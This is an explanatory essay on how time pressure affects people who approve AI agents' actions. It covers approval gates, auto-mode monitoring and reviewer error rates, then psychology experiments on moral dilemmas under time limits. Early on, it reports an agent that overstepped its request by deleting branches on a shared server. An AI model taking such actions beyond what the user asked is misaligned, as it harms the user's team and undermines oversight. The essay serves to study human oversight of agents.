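# How time pressure affects human approval of AI agents' actions

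## What is an approval gate, and what puts its reviewer under time pressure?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text, it has tools, meaning programs it can start, accounts it can use and files it can change. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, also defines agents by their tools. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool use in the study's data, which is why so much of the evidence on approvals comes from programmers.

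An agent can do damage as fast as it can do work, so many systems stop it before risky steps. An approval gate is a point at which an agent must stop until a person, the reviewer, accepts or refuses its proposed action. The reviewer is often the user, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that this double role is awkward because the same person wants the task done and has to police how the agent does it. Reviewers are under time pressure when they have, or feel they have, less time than a careful decision would take, even if there is no time limit.

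### One command, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of agents overstepping. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Some exist only on the programmer's own computer, others on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched a group of them, and issued a command to delete that group. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

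With an approval gate in front of that command, the program around the model checks what the model wrote against a set of rules, finds that it needs approval, and holds it back. The reviewer sees a prompt with the command, perhaps a line of explanation, and a choice to allow or refuse it. If the reviewer allows it, the program runs the command and passes the output back to the agent, which moves on to its next step. If the reviewer refuses, the branches stay where they are and the agent has to find another way or stop.

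A reviewer can press the key in a second, but deciding well takes longer because they have to notice that the command reaches the shared server, work out which branches the pattern matches, and know whether a colleague still needs one of them. The prompt may show none of this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They describe the job as prediction, because the reviewer has to foresee what a command will do, often halfway through other work, and the damage may leave no trace in the finished code.

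An approval gate can also cover a whole plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the agent reads files and writes out what it intends to do. Anthropic says that in most sessions the agent cannot edit the project until the user approves the plan. The user can then choose to approve each edit separately or let the agent continue under automatic checks. Approving the plan may therefore mean approving dozens of commands that the agent has not yet written. Plan approval replaces many short decisions with one longer one, which should help a reviewer in a hurry. But "remove old branches" looks harmless in a plan, and the problem in the example was in the exact command.

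In review after the fact, a person reads the agent's finished work, usually as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. There is no approval gate, and the reader can run tests, take a break and read the diff again. This works for changes that someone can undo, but not for a leaked password or an email to a customer. Being careful in this kind of review also doesn't guarantee being careful at a gate. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, those who read the agent's code carefully were about as likely as the rest to approve its actions without close scrutiny.

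Some people monitor the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that users moved toward this approach with experience. Newcomers let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. A monitored agent carries on unless the person interrupts it, whereas an agent at an approval gate waits for the person to respond.

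Products in late 2026 place their gates quite differently. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Manual mode was the usual starting point until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with auto mode, in which a second model checks actions instead of the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users still get some prompts in auto mode. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the second model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

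Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts out confined to a working folder. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the standard setting lets the agent read files, edit them and run commands in that folder without approval. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere, use the network, or call any outside tool whose maker has labelled the call destructive. These requests go to the user unless the user has assigned them to an automatic reviewer. The branch deletion would need approval because it uses the network to reach the shared server.

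Companies that build their own agents may have someone other than the user approve the agents' actions. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) suggests letting agents read freely, asking one reviewer about low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The workflow pauses while an approval application notifies the reviewer, and the task resumes or ends depending on the answer. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences along with the command, which leads to a better decision but gives the reviewer more to read.

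### Where the hurry comes from

Some gates have a deadline. When an agent in auto mode tries to delete something like the user's home directory, Claude Code's terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown, and the program refuses the deletion if time runs out, so this deadline puts little pressure on the reviewer. AWS also recommends a time window, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or ends in a safe default, typically refusal. A window that ended in approval would be far more dangerous, because the action would go ahead whenever the reviewer ran out of time.

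Requests can also pile up. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and found that some planned and started the next task while one agent worked. Suppose someone runs six agents, and each stops for approval after about five minutes of work. A request then arrives roughly every 50 seconds. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each has most of the day free, but one who spends a minute does little else and usually has at least one agent waiting. Each careful review delays the next one, even though nobody has set a time limit.

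Reviewers are also under pressure because the agent's task cannot progress until they respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as a reason for cutting prompts: a user who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away. The company later reported that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Anthropic is reporting on its own feature, and the teams that switched may have been busier anyway. Still, a manager who believes the figure has a reason to resent slow approvals.

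Some of this pressure comes from coworkers. Half of the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, although the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and concerned code, not commands.

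Interruption also puts reviewers under time pressure, because they were doing something else when the prompt appeared and want to get back to it. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether interruptions slow the interrupted task. Mark, Gudith and Klocke, in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks sooner and no worse, but with more stress, frustration and felt time pressure, as if they were rushing to make up lost time. Conard and Marsh, in *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time*, gave 110 students a jigsaw puzzle and found that the uninterrupted group was 26% faster than students interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times.

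Both experiments timed the main task, but at an approval gate the decision that matters is the interruption. A study of computer security warnings comes closer to this situation. It measured participants' brain activity while they worked at a computer. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, a summary from the researchers' university, reports much less activity when a warning interrupted a task than when people dealt with the warning by itself. The researchers recommend showing warnings at natural pauses, such as while a page loads. An agent can reach a risky step at any time, so its approval request may interrupt the reviewer in the middle of a sentence.

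Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests repeat. It can happen without time pressure, and time pressure can cause mistakes even on the first request. In a test that Anthropic ran with paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already answered. Extra time does little for a reviewer who has stopped reading, while a reviewer facing a countdown gets little help from having fewer requests. The two problems often occur together, and a long queue causes both. A fast approval may also have another explanation, such as a reviewer who has run that exact command every day for years.

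Psychologists often describe such cases with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic, intuitive thinking based on rules of thumb from slow, deliberate thinking that takes effort. Many authors, including Mitchell and colleagues, call these System 1 and System 2. A reviewer relying on intuition recognises a familiar-looking delete command and approves it before reading to the end of the line, while one who deliberates stops to check which server the command will reach. Intuition is often right, and an expert's quick glance can be more accurate than a beginner's long study. But Mitchell and colleagues worry that routine decisions favour fast thinking and that people do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task, even when the request in front of them is unusual.

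### Two errors and four measures

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful proposal or by refusing a harmless one. The first error may lead to the loss of a database, while the second usually causes some delay as the agent tries another route. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless proposals refused.

Imagine 1,000 proposed actions, of which 10 are harmful and 990 harmless. Harm this rare is plausible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform were irreversible, and most irreversible actions, such as sending a customer an email, do no harm. If only risky actions needed approval, a larger share of them would be harmful. The four reviewers below are hypothetical.

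| Reviewer | Harmful refused, of 10 | Harmless refused, of 990 | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 8 | 99 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Hurried, slower to refuse | 4 | 9 | 40% | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| Hurried, sees less | 4 | 99 | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | unknown |

The unhurried reviewer makes 101 mistakes (2 harmful approvals and 99 needless refusals), while the reviewer who approves everything makes 10. Rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal, therefore has the higher accuracy, 99% compared with about 90%. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when harm is rare, so the catch rate and the false refusal rate have to appear side by side.

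Even the pair needs some interpretation. Suppose every proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless proposals mostly look innocent and harmful ones mostly look worse, but the two groups overlap. The refusal threshold is how suspicious a proposal must look before the reviewer refuses it. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells harmful proposals from harmless ones, whatever their general readiness to refuse. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations:

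d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the unhurried reviewer, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. Real impressions may not follow bell curves, but the calculation separates the reviewer's ability to distinguish bad actions from good ones and their general readiness to reject, which the catch rate alone combines.

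Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The same thing can happen in software: when Anthropic added a second, more careful stage to its automatic reviewer, wrongly blocked actions fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. (The second stage also reasons at more length, so more than the threshold changed.)

The two hurried reviewers in the table both catch 4 harmful proposals out of 10, half as many as the unhurried one. The first can still tell good proposals from bad equally well but is less willing to refuse, so needless refusals fall from 99 to 9. The second refuses as many harmless proposals as before but misses more harmful ones, because it is worse at telling the two apart. Urging the first reviewer to be stricter would bring the catch rate back up, but needless refusals would also return to their old level.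 Giving the second the same advice would mostly produce more refusals of harmless work.

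## Do time limits change people's answers to moral dilemmas?

Approval gates for AI agents are new, but psychologists have spent more than a decade asking people yes-or-no questions about doing harm under time limits. Much of this work uses sacrificial dilemmas, short stories in which someone can save several people only by killing another. The two best known involve a runaway trolley. In the switch dilemma, as Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues worded it in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), you are driving a trolley towards five railway workmen and can hit a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing above the tracks next to a very large stranger and can save the five only by pushing the stranger into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch, but most say it is wrong to push the stranger, even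 though both acts sacrifice one person to save five.

Saying yes is the consequentialist answer (many of the papers call it "utilitarian"), because consequentialism judges an act by its results and one death is a better result than five. Saying no is the deontological answer. Deontology also judges acts by duties and rights, so killing an innocent person can be wrong even when it saves more lives. Researchers usually apply these labels without knowing people's reasons, so someone who says no out of panic still counts as having given a deontological answer.

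Philosophers disagree about which answer to a dilemma is right, such as whether to push the stranger, so the experiments can't measure how often people catch mistakes. This limits what we can learn from them about approval gates, where a reviewer can make a mistake, for example by letting an agent delete the wrong branches. The experiments can still show whether a time limit by itself changes what people are willing to approve.

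### Greene's prediction

The psychologist Joshua Greene predicted that time limits would change people's answers. In the early 2000s, he and his colleagues applied dual-process theory to moral judgment, and *Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) spells out what the theory implies for people in a hurry. The thought of pushing someone to their death triggers a fast emotional reaction that inclines people to say no. Counting the lives on each side is slower and inclines them to say yes. To approve of pushing the stranger, people have to suppress the emotional reaction while they finish counting, which takes time and effort. Hitting a switch barely triggers that reaction, so there is little to suppress.

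If this is right, a time limit should produce more deontological answers, but only in what Greene called personal dilemmas, where someone harms the victim directly. The effect should be clearest when the harm is also the means to the good outcome, as when the stranger's body stops the trolley, rather than a side effect, like the death of the workman on the side track.

Early evidence for the theory was indirect. In 2008, Greene and colleagues had 82 people do a digit-search task while considering the dilemmas. As the theory predicts, the task slowed consequentialist answers by about three-quarters of a second and did not affect the speed of deontological ones, but the share of each answer stayed the same. A proper test had to control the time people were given to answer, because response times are weak evidence. People tend to take longer over whichever answer is unusual for the dilemma,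 and Tinghög and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 26 experiments in which response time did not reliably predict the kind of answer.

### Eight seconds against three minutes

Suter and Hertwig tested the effect of time limits on 67 psychology students at the University of Basel. Each student answered ten dilemmas, five impersonal and five personal. In two of the personal dilemmas, the death was a side effect. In the other three, which Suter and Hertwig call "high-conflict", it was a means to an end (these involve a submarine, a crying baby and an overcrowded lifeboat). The students had up to 35 seconds to read each story, and then saw a second screen with the question of whether the act was morally right. 33 students had eight seconds to click yes or no, with a countdown above the question. The other 34 had to wait three minutes before they could answer.

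In the high-conflict dilemmas, the hurried students said no 52% of the time, compared with 31% for the students who waited. This large difference appeared where the theory predicts it. In personal dilemmas where the death was a side effect, the figures were 21% for the hurried students and 26% for those who waited. In impersonal dilemmas, they were 42% and 35%. Neither of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them.

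In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig used instructions instead of a clock. They told half of the 80 students to answer as quickly and intuitively as possible and the other half to take as long as they liked. The quick group took about 4.5 seconds on average and the others about 12. The result was almost the same as in the first experiment, with 50% of the quick group answering no and 32% of the others. So the gap didn't depend on an artificial three-minute wait.

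These results are weaker than they look. They rest on only three stories, so a gap of 21 percentage points is less than one changed answer per student. The eight-second limit in the first experiment hardly mattered, because the hurried students took under three seconds on average and only three of them missed an answer. Many had probably made up their minds while reading. No group could answer at its own pace, so the gap could come from the hurry, the forced wait, or both.

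Results from another group of students make the theory's explanation less certain. These students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They said no 31% of the time, the same as the students who had deliberated for three minutes. Something had changed during the delay without any conscious counting of lives. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control the first gut reaction, but it seems just as possible that the reaction fades.

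The most important detail for approval gates is that students in both groups of the Basel experiment read each story before any clock started. They took about 27 or 28 seconds, so they knew what they were deciding about. At most approval gates, reviewers must read and decide in the same few seconds, so a hurried reviewer may approve something they haven't understood, a problem the experiment largely avoided.

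### Later experiments disagree

Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, suspected that Suter and Hertwig's students had used their reading time to decide. They showed 189 Illinois undergraduates each story as scrolling text, about two and a half lines at a time, so that nobody could finish early and start thinking about the answer. Hurried students then had an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, depending on the length of the question, and two more seconds after a warning. The comparison group had unlimited time, which is a fairer comparison for testing the effect of hurry than a forced wait.

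The time limit reduced consequentialist answers, but not in the pattern that Greene's theory predicts. In stories about killing someone deliberately and by personal force, 43% of answers were yes without a limit and 36% with one. In stories where the death was a side effect and involved no personal force, the figures were 54% and 39%. The drop was about twice as large in the second group, where the stories should hardly have caused an emotional reaction according to the theory. Even with unlimited time, students decided faster about deliberate, hands-on killing (4.3 seconds) than about side-effect deaths (6.2 seconds), although deliberate killing involves more inner conflict in Greene's theory.

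In all these stories yes meant acting, so a habit of saying no when hurried could also explain the results. Cummins and Cummins tested this with 65 more students, who gave one answer within six seconds and then a second with no limit. Half judged whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to act, which made yes the deontological answer. With either wording, the quick answers were less consequentialist in the dilemmas that divided people most and took them longest, and no other category showed a reliable change. This counts against a habit of saying no but doesn't rule out a preference for doing nothing, because the deontological answer meant not acting under both wordings.

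Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had 35 seconds per dilemma, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Over four dilemmas, the hurried group gave consequentialist answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the others. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction. In the footbridge dilemma, the standard example of the emotional alarm, 25% of hurried people approved of pushing the stranger, compared with 15% of those who waited. The results leaned in the predicted direction only in the lifeboat dilemma, where 46% of the hurried group and 51% of the others gave consequentialist answers. A companion experiment kept 311 people mentally busy instead of hurrying them and also found no overall effect.

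The 35-second limit covered both reading and deciding. The footbridge story and its question run to about 120 words, which take around half a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so many people would have had only a few seconds left to decide. This resembles an approval gate more closely than the Basel design does. Tinghög and colleagues also checked their method in a separate session, using a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. Of the hurried people, 34% gave that answer, compared with 18% of those who had to wait. But the puzzle had a seven-second limit, so this result is weak evidence of how people think under a 35-second limit.

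*Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024) again compared an eight-second limit with unlimited time. In Padua, 53 students each answered 60 sacrificial dilemmas. They read each story at their own pace, and the limit applied only to the screen with the proposed act. The hurried group took a little over half as long as the others and gave practically the same answers. Groups of 25 and 28 people are too small to rule out a moderate effect, but 60 dilemmas measure each person's judgments much more reliably than three do.

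In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) found more consequentialist answers under time pressure, although they had expected fewer. They read a version of the switch dilemma aloud to 119 women students in Japan, who then had five seconds to mark an answer. Under that limit, 52.9% favoured pulling the lever, the consequentialist choice. The figure was 43.7% when the same women answered again without a limit, and 37.0% after about five minutes of discussion in small groups.

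The researchers think the extra time made the students worry about responsibility. On a questionnaire, the women who least wanted to be responsible for harming one person were less likely to favour pulling the lever, while agreement with deontological principles had no consistent effect. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because everyone answered in the same order and filled in the questionnaire between the first two answers. The questions about responsibility and regret could themselves have caused the worry. Still, a reviewer who approves an AI agent's action also takes on responsibility, and may well use extra time to think about blame.

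Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas*, challenge the idea that consequentialist answers need slow thinking. Their four online experiments, with more than 2,200 people in total, suggest that some people's consequentialist answers are intuitive. *Dual processes and moral conflict*, by Białek and De Neys (2017), supports a similar view with a different method. People who gave deontological answers were less confident, and found the decision harder, when saving more lives required breaking a moral rule, even when a demanding second task kept their minds busy. They had apparently noticed the lives at stake without much deliberation. If both kinds of answer can be intuitive, there is no obvious reason for a deadline to favour either one.

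Greene's theory has more support from research without time limits. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, report eight studies in which people who reason more also tend to give more consequentialist answers. But a difference between reflective and unreflective people doesn't show how a reflective person would answer with only eight seconds to decide.

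The table shows the share of consequentialist answers in the main experiments. For Suter and Hertwig, this is the share of "yes" answers, calculated from the "no" answers reported above.

| Experiment | Type of dilemma | Hurried | More time | Did the limit cover reading the story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig | Personal, death as a means | 48% | 69% | No |
| Cummins and Cummins | Personal force, death intended | 36% | 43% | No |
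| Cummins and Cummins | No personal force, death as a side effect | 39% | 54% | No |
| Tinghög and colleagues | Footbridge | 25% | 15% | Yes |
| Tinghög and colleagues | Switch | 66% | 59% | Yes |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Switch | 53% | 44% | No |
| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues | Footbridge-like | 22% | 22% | No |
| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues | Switch-like | 71% | 68% | No |

The disagreement does not seem to come from whether the time limit included reading time, because the Japanese students heard the story before the clock started and their answers still shifted in the same direction as those of Tinghög's participants.

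### Two meta-analyses

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Some studies used time limits or delays, while others gave people a second task, tired or stressed them, or prompted them to think in a particular way. The meta-analysis measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, corrected for small samples. A positive g means the result was in the direction Greene predicted. The average g was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12, just short of statistical significance. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

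Even an average of 0.06 may be too high. Hardly any of the published studies with small samples had results that went against Greene, although chance alone should have produced some. This suggests publication bias, meaning that studies with unwelcome results were less likely to be published. One standard correction, which estimates what the missing studies would have found, lowers the average to −0.02. Another lowers it to −0.11 but tends to overcorrect, so about zero is a reasonable estimate.

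The effect was also no clearer where Greene's theory predicts it should be. In studies that used only high-conflict personal dilemmas, the kind that produced the Basel result, the average effect was 0.05, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average of the 33 effects, out of 109, that came from time limits and delays was not significant either. Student samples did show a significant average effect of 0.15. This fits the Basel and Illinois results but not those from the Padua students, and Greene's theory doesn't explain why students should differ.

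*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Alina Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion. It covers 731 effects from 139 studies and finds that intuitive thinking favours deontological answers, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26).

An odds ratio needs translating. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. If half of a group says no when people have time to think, the odds of a no are 0.5/0.5 = 1. Multiplying by 1.18 gives odds of 1.18, and turning these back into a share gives

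1.18 / (1 + 1.18) ≈ 0.54

So the share of deontological answers rises from 50% to about 54%, with a confidence interval of about 52% to 56%. For comparison, Suter and Hertwig's 52% against 31% is an odds ratio of about 2.4.

The two meta-analyses have similar estimates, although only one found a significant effect. The standard formula converts a g of 0.06 into an odds ratio of about 1.11 (exp(0.06 × π/√3)), which would move a 50% answer rate to about 53%. The analysis that reported this g therefore estimates a shift of about three percentage points before any correction for bias, and the other estimates about four.

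Much of the difference in significance comes from precision. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues' 2025 analysis had about twice as many studies and far more effects, which gave it an interval so narrow that even the smaller estimate from 2024 would have been significant. The inclusion rules also differed. The 2024 analysis included only English-language studies of adults that asked whether an act was right or acceptable. It excluded studies that asked people what they themselves would do, a question that can get a different answer. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues searched both published and unpublished work. Both analyses used multilevel models, which account for the tendency of results from the same study to be similar, but the 2025 model was also multivariate, so it could handle several related outcomes together.

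Publication bias is harder to settle. If small studies with disappointing results never reached a journal, collecting more journal articles won't fix the problem, though searching for unpublished work should help. The most sensible reading of the two analyses seems to be that the true effect is between zero and four percentage points. Both averages also combine time limits with other ways of making people think less or more, so neither measures the effect of time limits alone.

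### The dilemma matters more than the clock

The studies in the 2024 analysis differed by much more than chance would explain, so their average could hide effects that cancel each other out. Within a single experiment, Tinghög and colleagues found that time pressure raised approval of pushing the stranger off the footbridge but slightly lowered approval of throwing an injured person out of the lifeboat. Both acts are personal and use the victim's death or removal as the means. One difference is that the person in the lifeboat was going to die anyway. Perhaps some people needed time to take in that detail, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and one odd result among four dilemmas isn't surprising.

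Research on other kinds of moral decision also doesn't show that time pressure generally pushes people towards refusal. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people judged a range of moral scenarios and statements. Hurried participants answered in less than half the time the others took, but their average judgments did not differ significantly. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, used everyday stories in which someone needs help while the participant is busy with an important task. They gave 150 people in China unlimited time, three seconds or 1.9 seconds to decide, and both time limits made people more willing to help. In a second experiment, people were more willing to help when the person in trouble was close to them, and time limits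 made less difference in those cases.

In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people had a role somewhat like a reviewer's: they watched videos of a simulated automated car and could make it change lanes. Five pedestrians appeared one, two or three seconds before impact, sometimes with a single pedestrian in the other lane. Participants generally steered the car away from the five. The study had no group without time pressure, so it can't show how time pressure affected their choices, but it suggests that people can choose to save the larger number very quickly. The outcomes were also easy to see on screen, unlike the effects of most shell commands.

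The type of dilemma has a far larger effect than the time limit. In the Padua experiment, about 70% of answers were consequentialist in switch-like dilemmas and 22% in footbridge-like ones, while the time limit changed these shares by at most three points. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, answers to the switch and footbridge dilemmas differed by more than 40 points with or without time pressure, and the time limit changed answers by at most ten points. A deadline for approving an AI agent's action is therefore unlikely to make reviewers much more or less willing to accept harm for a good result, and the direction of any change would depend on the case. This applies only to reviewers who already know what the action will do, because the dilemmas state how many people would die under each option.

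## Does hurry push people towards yes or towards no?

Designers of approval gates need to know whether hurried reviewers tend to approve harmful actions or refuse harmless ones. In the dilemma experiments, time pressure had little effect on average in either direction, but people can give the same yes or no for different reasons.

Someone who won't push the stranger off the footbridge may be following a rule against killing, may not care much about the difference between one death and five, or may just want to stay out of it. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a variant in which the man is already falling off the bridge. His body will stop the trolley, but you could save him by grabbing his arm. You would now have to act to protect him, and more people would die if you did. If someone does nothing in both cases, a rule about protecting the man can't explain it.

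Yes answers are also hard to interpret. People with strong psychopathic traits are more willing to push the stranger because the harm bothers them less, not because they care more about consequences. When Gawronski and Ng pooled studies that separate the possible reasons, they found that these people respond slightly less to consequences than others do (a correlation of −0.15) and much less to moral norms (−0.45).

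### Four versions of one dilemma

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate these reasons. C stands for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms, and I for a general preference for inaction over action. "Norm" here means only that one should not directly harm a person and should prevent direct harm to a person.

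The method requires four versions of each story. In one story, you direct a hospital in a developing country. A foreign student volunteering there has an immune deficiency and has caught a rare, contagious virus.

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm forbids acting** | Give her a medicine that will kill her but stop a virus deadly to children and the elderly | Give her the same medicine, although the virus only causes stomach cramps |
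| **A norm requires acting** | Send her home for treatment that will save her, at the risk of spreading a virus that causes cramps | Send her home for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus |

Most dilemma research uses only the top left version, which has the structure of the trolley problem. In the top right and bottom left versions, norms and consequences support the same choice.

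The model treats each answer as the end of a path with up to three forks. With probability C, the consequences settle the answer. If they don't, the norm settles it with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I, so an I above 0.5 means a preference for inaction. Adding up the paths that end in action gives one equation for each version:

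- Forbidden, more good than harm: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Forbidden, more harm than good: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Required, more good than harm: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Required, more harm than good: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves C. There are four observed shares and only three unknowns, so researchers look for the values that fit best and can check whether the fit is good enough.

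Suppose 36% of unhurried people act in the trolley-like version, and a time limit lowers this to 28%. A change in any one of the three numbers could have caused the drop, which is why the extra versions are useful.

| Hypothetical group | C | N | I | Forbidden, more good | Forbidden, more harm | Required, more good | Required, more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 36% | 16% | 76% | 56% |
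| Hurried, cares less about consequences | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 28% | 18% | 73% | 63% |
| Hurried, cares more about norms | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 28% | 8% | 88% | 68% |
| Hurried, readier to do nothing | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 28% | 8% | 68% | 48% |

An experiment with only trolley-like dilemmas can't distinguish the three hurried groups, although they would behave very differently in other dilemmas. The last group acts less in every version. The group that cares less about consequences acts less in two versions and more in the other two, so hurry has made its answers depend less on what is at stake without pushing them towards yes or no overall.

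### Memory tasks and deadlines

The 2017 paper by Gawronski and colleagues includes two experiments on mental load, each with 194 American online workers. Participants answered the dilemmas while doing either a demanding memory task or an easier one. According to the model, the demanding task raised the preference for inaction and left sensitivity to consequences and norms unchanged. In trolley-like dilemmas, that preference can make people seem less consequentialist, as Greene's theory predicts for a busy mind, even though they are just as responsive to the number of lives.

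*The influence of decision time on sensitivity for consequences, moral norms* (Kroneisen and Steghaus, 2021) tested time pressure most directly and found a different effect. Among 199 people in Germany, time pressure reduced sensitivity to consequences. It had no significant effect on sensitivity to norms or the preference for inaction, according to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023). This pattern resembles the second row of the invented table. A follow-up with 168 people replaced the deadline with instructions to answer quickly and intuitively or to think carefully, and none of the three numbers changed significantly.

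The difference between the two results matters for approval gates. If doing nothing at a gate means refusing, the memory-task result looks like a lower refusal threshold, meaning that reviewers refuse more readily. The deadline result looks more like lower sensitivity, meaning that reviewers are less able to tell which actions to refuse, and instructions can't make them see problems they don't have time to notice.

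Neither result is secure. Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies of load, deadlines, instructions and thinking style, and found that more reflection went with slightly more sensitivity to consequences (a correlation of 0.08) and to norms (0.12). The correlation with the preference for inaction was −0.001, but the model measures this preference unreliably, so less thinking could still make people more passive without the pooled analysis detecting it. When the same people answered the dilemmas again a month later, their scores for consequences and norms correlated above 0.8 with the first round, but their scores for inaction correlated at only 0.41. Stress often accompanies a deadline, and the few studies of it in the same review suggest that it strengthens the preference for inaction.

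There are other reasons for doubt. *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, compares the memory-task result with experiments by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys. Their participants gave a first answer under both a deadline and a mental load, and then a second answer with neither. The great majority of people whose second answer was consequentialist had given the same answer the first time, although the first answers should have been less consequentialist if load makes people passive. In the experiments by Tinghög and colleagues, people under load gave slightly fewer consequentialist answers than their comparison group, whereas people in a hurry gave slightly more. Both differences could easily be chance, but they are a reason to be cautious about using memory tasks as a stand-in for deadlines.

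### Is doing nothing a moral principle?

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) argue in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that the model should not separate a preference for inaction from deontology, since "first, do no harm" is a rule about acting. Earlier research found that many people oppose a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many people as the disease. If they oppose it only because they dislike acting, Baron and Goodwin say, then that dislike is why they depart from consequentialism, and there is no separate bias to subtract.

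They object on practical grounds that nobody can swap action and inaction while keeping everything else the same. In one of the model's stories, a surgeon considers killing a patient to give his organs to others. In the swapped version, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing so. Most people feel a much stronger duty not to kill than to stop someone else from killing. Blocking a colleague also has other consequences, such as hurt feelings and weakened authority, and the colleague may know something the surgeon doesn't.

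In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) accept that general inaction can count as deontological and that some of their labels are misleading. They still want to measure general inaction separately from norm-following, because a person who follows norms acts when a norm requires it, while a person who prefers inaction doesn't. They say the model describes patterns in answers, and they make no claim about the thinking behind them. They therefore don't mind if participants would name different norms when asked, provided that the answers change when the story does. A later check of every story found that one, about ransom for an abducted journalist, failed this test, and the researchers recommended dropping it.

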